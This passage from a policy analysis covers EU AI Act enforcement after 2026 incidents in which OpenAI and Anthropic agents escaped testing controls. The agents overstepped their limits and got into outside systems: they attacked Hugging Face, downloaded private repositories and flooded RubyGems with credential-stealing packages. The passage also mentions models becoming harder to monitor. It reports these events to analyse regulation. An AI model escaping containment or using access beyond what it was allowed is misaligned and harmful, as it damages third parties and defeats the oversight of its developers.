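Mätzler notes that the August letters, each titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than their title suggests. Their questions were based on the assumption that providers had used the year to write their documentation and appoint a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk, the legal term for the most capable models, got further questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

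By then the Commission had two incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped internal controls and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three escapes, in which its models had got into the systems of three outside organizations. It said a misunderstanding with its testing partner had given the models internet access.

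Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. On October 14, Euronews reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the same day that the Office "has started enforcing these rules" (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

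In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In the latest news, Bloomberg reported on December 4, based on a leak, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

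This is quick compared with the two and a half years that websites waited for the first cookie fine. But a fine can come long after a case opens. The Commission opened proceedings against Elon Musk's X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023, and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would face a fine around the end of 2028. A firm with an annual discount factor of 0.8 gives a penalty two years away 64% of the weight of an immediate one. By then both companies will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

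### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The companies were testing their models when the escapes happened, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his view and the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who said that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The OpenAI incident affected EU customers.

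LawAI gives the Commission some better arguments. OpenAI released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on July 9, during the incident, although the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Act also requires developers to test their models by attacking them, so it would be odd if nothing that happened in such a test could count.

The legal case for a duty to report is weaker. Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident with AI products in mind, and it covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Property seems to mean physical objects, and the agents at Hugging Face didn't damage any. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but LawAI points out that the guidelines don't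 bind firms or courts.

If there is a 50% chance that the courts accept the Commission's reading, the expected penalty in the running example falls from 40 to 20. A firm with a compliance cost of 12 still complies, but one with a cost of 30 stops. A defeat would weaken the Commission beyond the one case, as the FCC found when Comcast beat it in court, because every developer would then know that the Commission had no authority over its tests.

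The Commission may therefore prefer to settle. Under Article 93, it can accept a firm's commitments and make them binding, which would probably suit a company that wants to avoid a public finding against it. The two companies would improve their safeguards, but no other developer would learn whether the Act covers its tests. A clear loss for the Commission in court might even be more useful in the long run, if it pushed lawmakers to close the gap in the law, as Congress did after Microsoft won its case over emails stored abroad.

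### The high-risk duties that the EU postponed

While the Commission was preparing to use its new powers, EU lawmakers delayed another part of the same Act. Its rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A July 2026 amendment moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. One reason was that the technical standards firms were supposed to follow weren't ready.

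What this taught firms depends on whether they had already prepared, and there is little good evidence on that. Many governments, however, had waited. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. A company that judged the urgency by its own national authority's behavior would have seen little reason to hurry.

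Suppose that preparing on time costs a firm 12 and preparing in a rush at the deadline costs 20. If the deadline moves back by a year, a firm that waited can prepare later for 12, which is equivalent to 9.6 today at a discount factor of 0.8. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of a postponement is above about 77%.

Suppose the firm thinks lawmakers are equally likely to be punctual, postponing one deadline in ten, or pliable, postponing nine in ten. It puts the chance of a postponement at 50% and prepares. After the postponement, it is 90% sure that they are pliable and puts the chance of another delay at 82%, so it waits next time. The firms that prepared for the first deadline paid 12, while their slower competitors paid the equivalent of 9.6.

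But the EU's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, as did most of the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content. In this example, if a firm counts one kept deadline and one postponed one, its estimate returns to 50% and it prepares. More than 180 organizations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to a separate code on labeling AI-generated content. This suggests that some firms took the August date seriously, although signing takes little effort.

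Lawmakers also changed the date openly, by passing an amendment, instead of leaving the rule in force and ignoring it as the US government did with TikTok. Firms that had prepared lost money, but they didn't see anyone break the law without punishment. The main harm is that firms have less reason to believe the next deadline. A company deciding in autumn 2027 whether to pay for an audit will remember that the amendment came only just before the old date.

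The postponement mostly concerns ordinary companies supervised by national authorities, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission will treat a few large developers.

### Lawsuits from American states

Bodies other than the Commission can also punish OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state sued the company on November 16, 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A nonprofit had already sued under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that case completely without merit.

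Other suits concern ChatGPT's users. Florida sued in June and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented the chatbot as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Also on October 14, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarizes.

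A firm adds up the penalties it expects from everyone who could punish it. In the running example, a regulator that punishes 20% of the violations it can prove creates an expected penalty of 8, too little to make the firm spend 12 on compliance. If a state also has a 10% chance of winning 60 in court, which adds 6, the total rises to 14 and the firm complies. In the TikTok case, by contrast, one official could promise not to enforce the law, and the hosts and app stores faced little risk of punishment from anyone else.

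State attorneys general may also find punishment easier than the Commission does. In the first section's game, the regulator did not punish because punishing lowered its payoff by 15 and brought it nothing in that round. Most state attorneys general are elected, and one who sues a large AI company on behalf of children may gain votes by doing so. Such a threat is credible even in a one-round game. But a company has less reason to cooperate with the Commission to move back down the pyramid if California is suing it for the same conduct.

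Lawsuits may also discourage firms from reporting incidents. Suppose that an incident costs a company 60 in lawsuits on average if it becomes public, and that having hidden it adds another 50. Hiding it is then cheaper if the chance of exposure is below about 55%. Hugging Face has its own engineers, so the attack on it was likely to come out. Other attacks are harder to trace. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI writes that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty about what the law requires may explain this as well as the risk of lawsuits does.

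LawAI suggests following aviation authorities in protecting firms that report. If protection from EU fines were worth 20 to the company, it would gain from staying silent only if the chance of exposure was below about 36%. But the Commission can't promise anything on California's behalf, and the Act lets it share some of what it learns with American regulators.

California's AI law requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face often wouldn't qualify. An executive order now asks state officials to recommend a wider definition. The EU's reporting duty is broader, but Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. LawAI notes that OpenAI also told the AI Office about it.

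### The pyramid at work, or delay

The letters could be the bottom of a working enforcement pyramid. In less than four months, the Commission has sent a round of requests to model providers, pressed the two companies whose models had escaped, asked them further questions and reportedly begun preparing formal cases. This order fits the Act, which lets the Commission evaluate a model for compliance if the information it requested is insufficient. Both companies disclosed their incidents and replied to the requests, so Ayres and Braithwaite would not expect the agency to start with a fine.

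The Commission has also publicly mentioned the sanctions at the top of the pyramid. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the AI Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission can also act against OpenAI under the Digital Services Act. On August 31, it placed ChatGPT under that law's strictest rules, with four months to comply. Those rules cover the public chatbot whatever the courts decide about testing.

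The less flattering explanation is that the Commission keeps writing letters to avoid tougher action. It received documents, found them insufficient, asked for information and then asked for more. The attack happened in July, but no evaluation, order or deadline for a fix has become public. An agency that feared losing in court or facing American retaliation would behave in much the same way.

The AI Office may also be short of people. Before the powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If a formal case against a large developer took ten of them, the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would take half. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes 60 outside experts who can help and who held a special meeting about loss of control on October 9. But they have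 other jobs and can't replace investigators.

Three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have sent the EU's leaders an open letter about enforcement. Uuk summarizes it as a call to follow the information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say about their models, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Without that capacity, the AI Office would have trouble knowing when to escalate.

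The evidence so far fits a working pyramid slightly better, mainly because the Commission acted so soon after it got its powers. The next few months should make it easier to tell. Suppose the Commission has a 70% chance of opening formal proceedings by the end of January if it means to escalate, and a 20% chance if it is stalling. An observer who now thinks both equally likely would be 78% sure that it means to escalate if it opens proceedings by then, and 27% sure if it doesn't.

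Opening a case takes the Commission little effort. An order under Article 92 for access to a model would be stronger evidence that it is willing to escalate, because it would need people who can test the model, and the company would have to comply or refuse. Another round of questions about the same incidents would suggest delay.

The Commission could also fine a company for an evasive or misleading answer. Such a case would depend much less on whether the Act covers testing, so it may be the easiest way for the Commission to show that it is willing to punish a leading developer.

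If the Commission settles instead, the procedural rules it adopted in July let it reopen the case if the firm breaks binding commitments. That threat needs conditions somebody can check, such as a dated outside test of whether a model can reach the internet from its test environment. A general promise to improve safety, like some of those that ended the Grok bans, would leave the Commission with little to enforce.

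Other developers' behavior is the hardest sign to interpret. At the paper mills, a single fine improved compliance at unpunished plants. The AI equivalent might be more incident reports from companies that the Commission hasn't questioned, but a rise could also mean more incidents. A better measure would be the share of publicly known incidents that the developer had reported to the AI Office before they became public.
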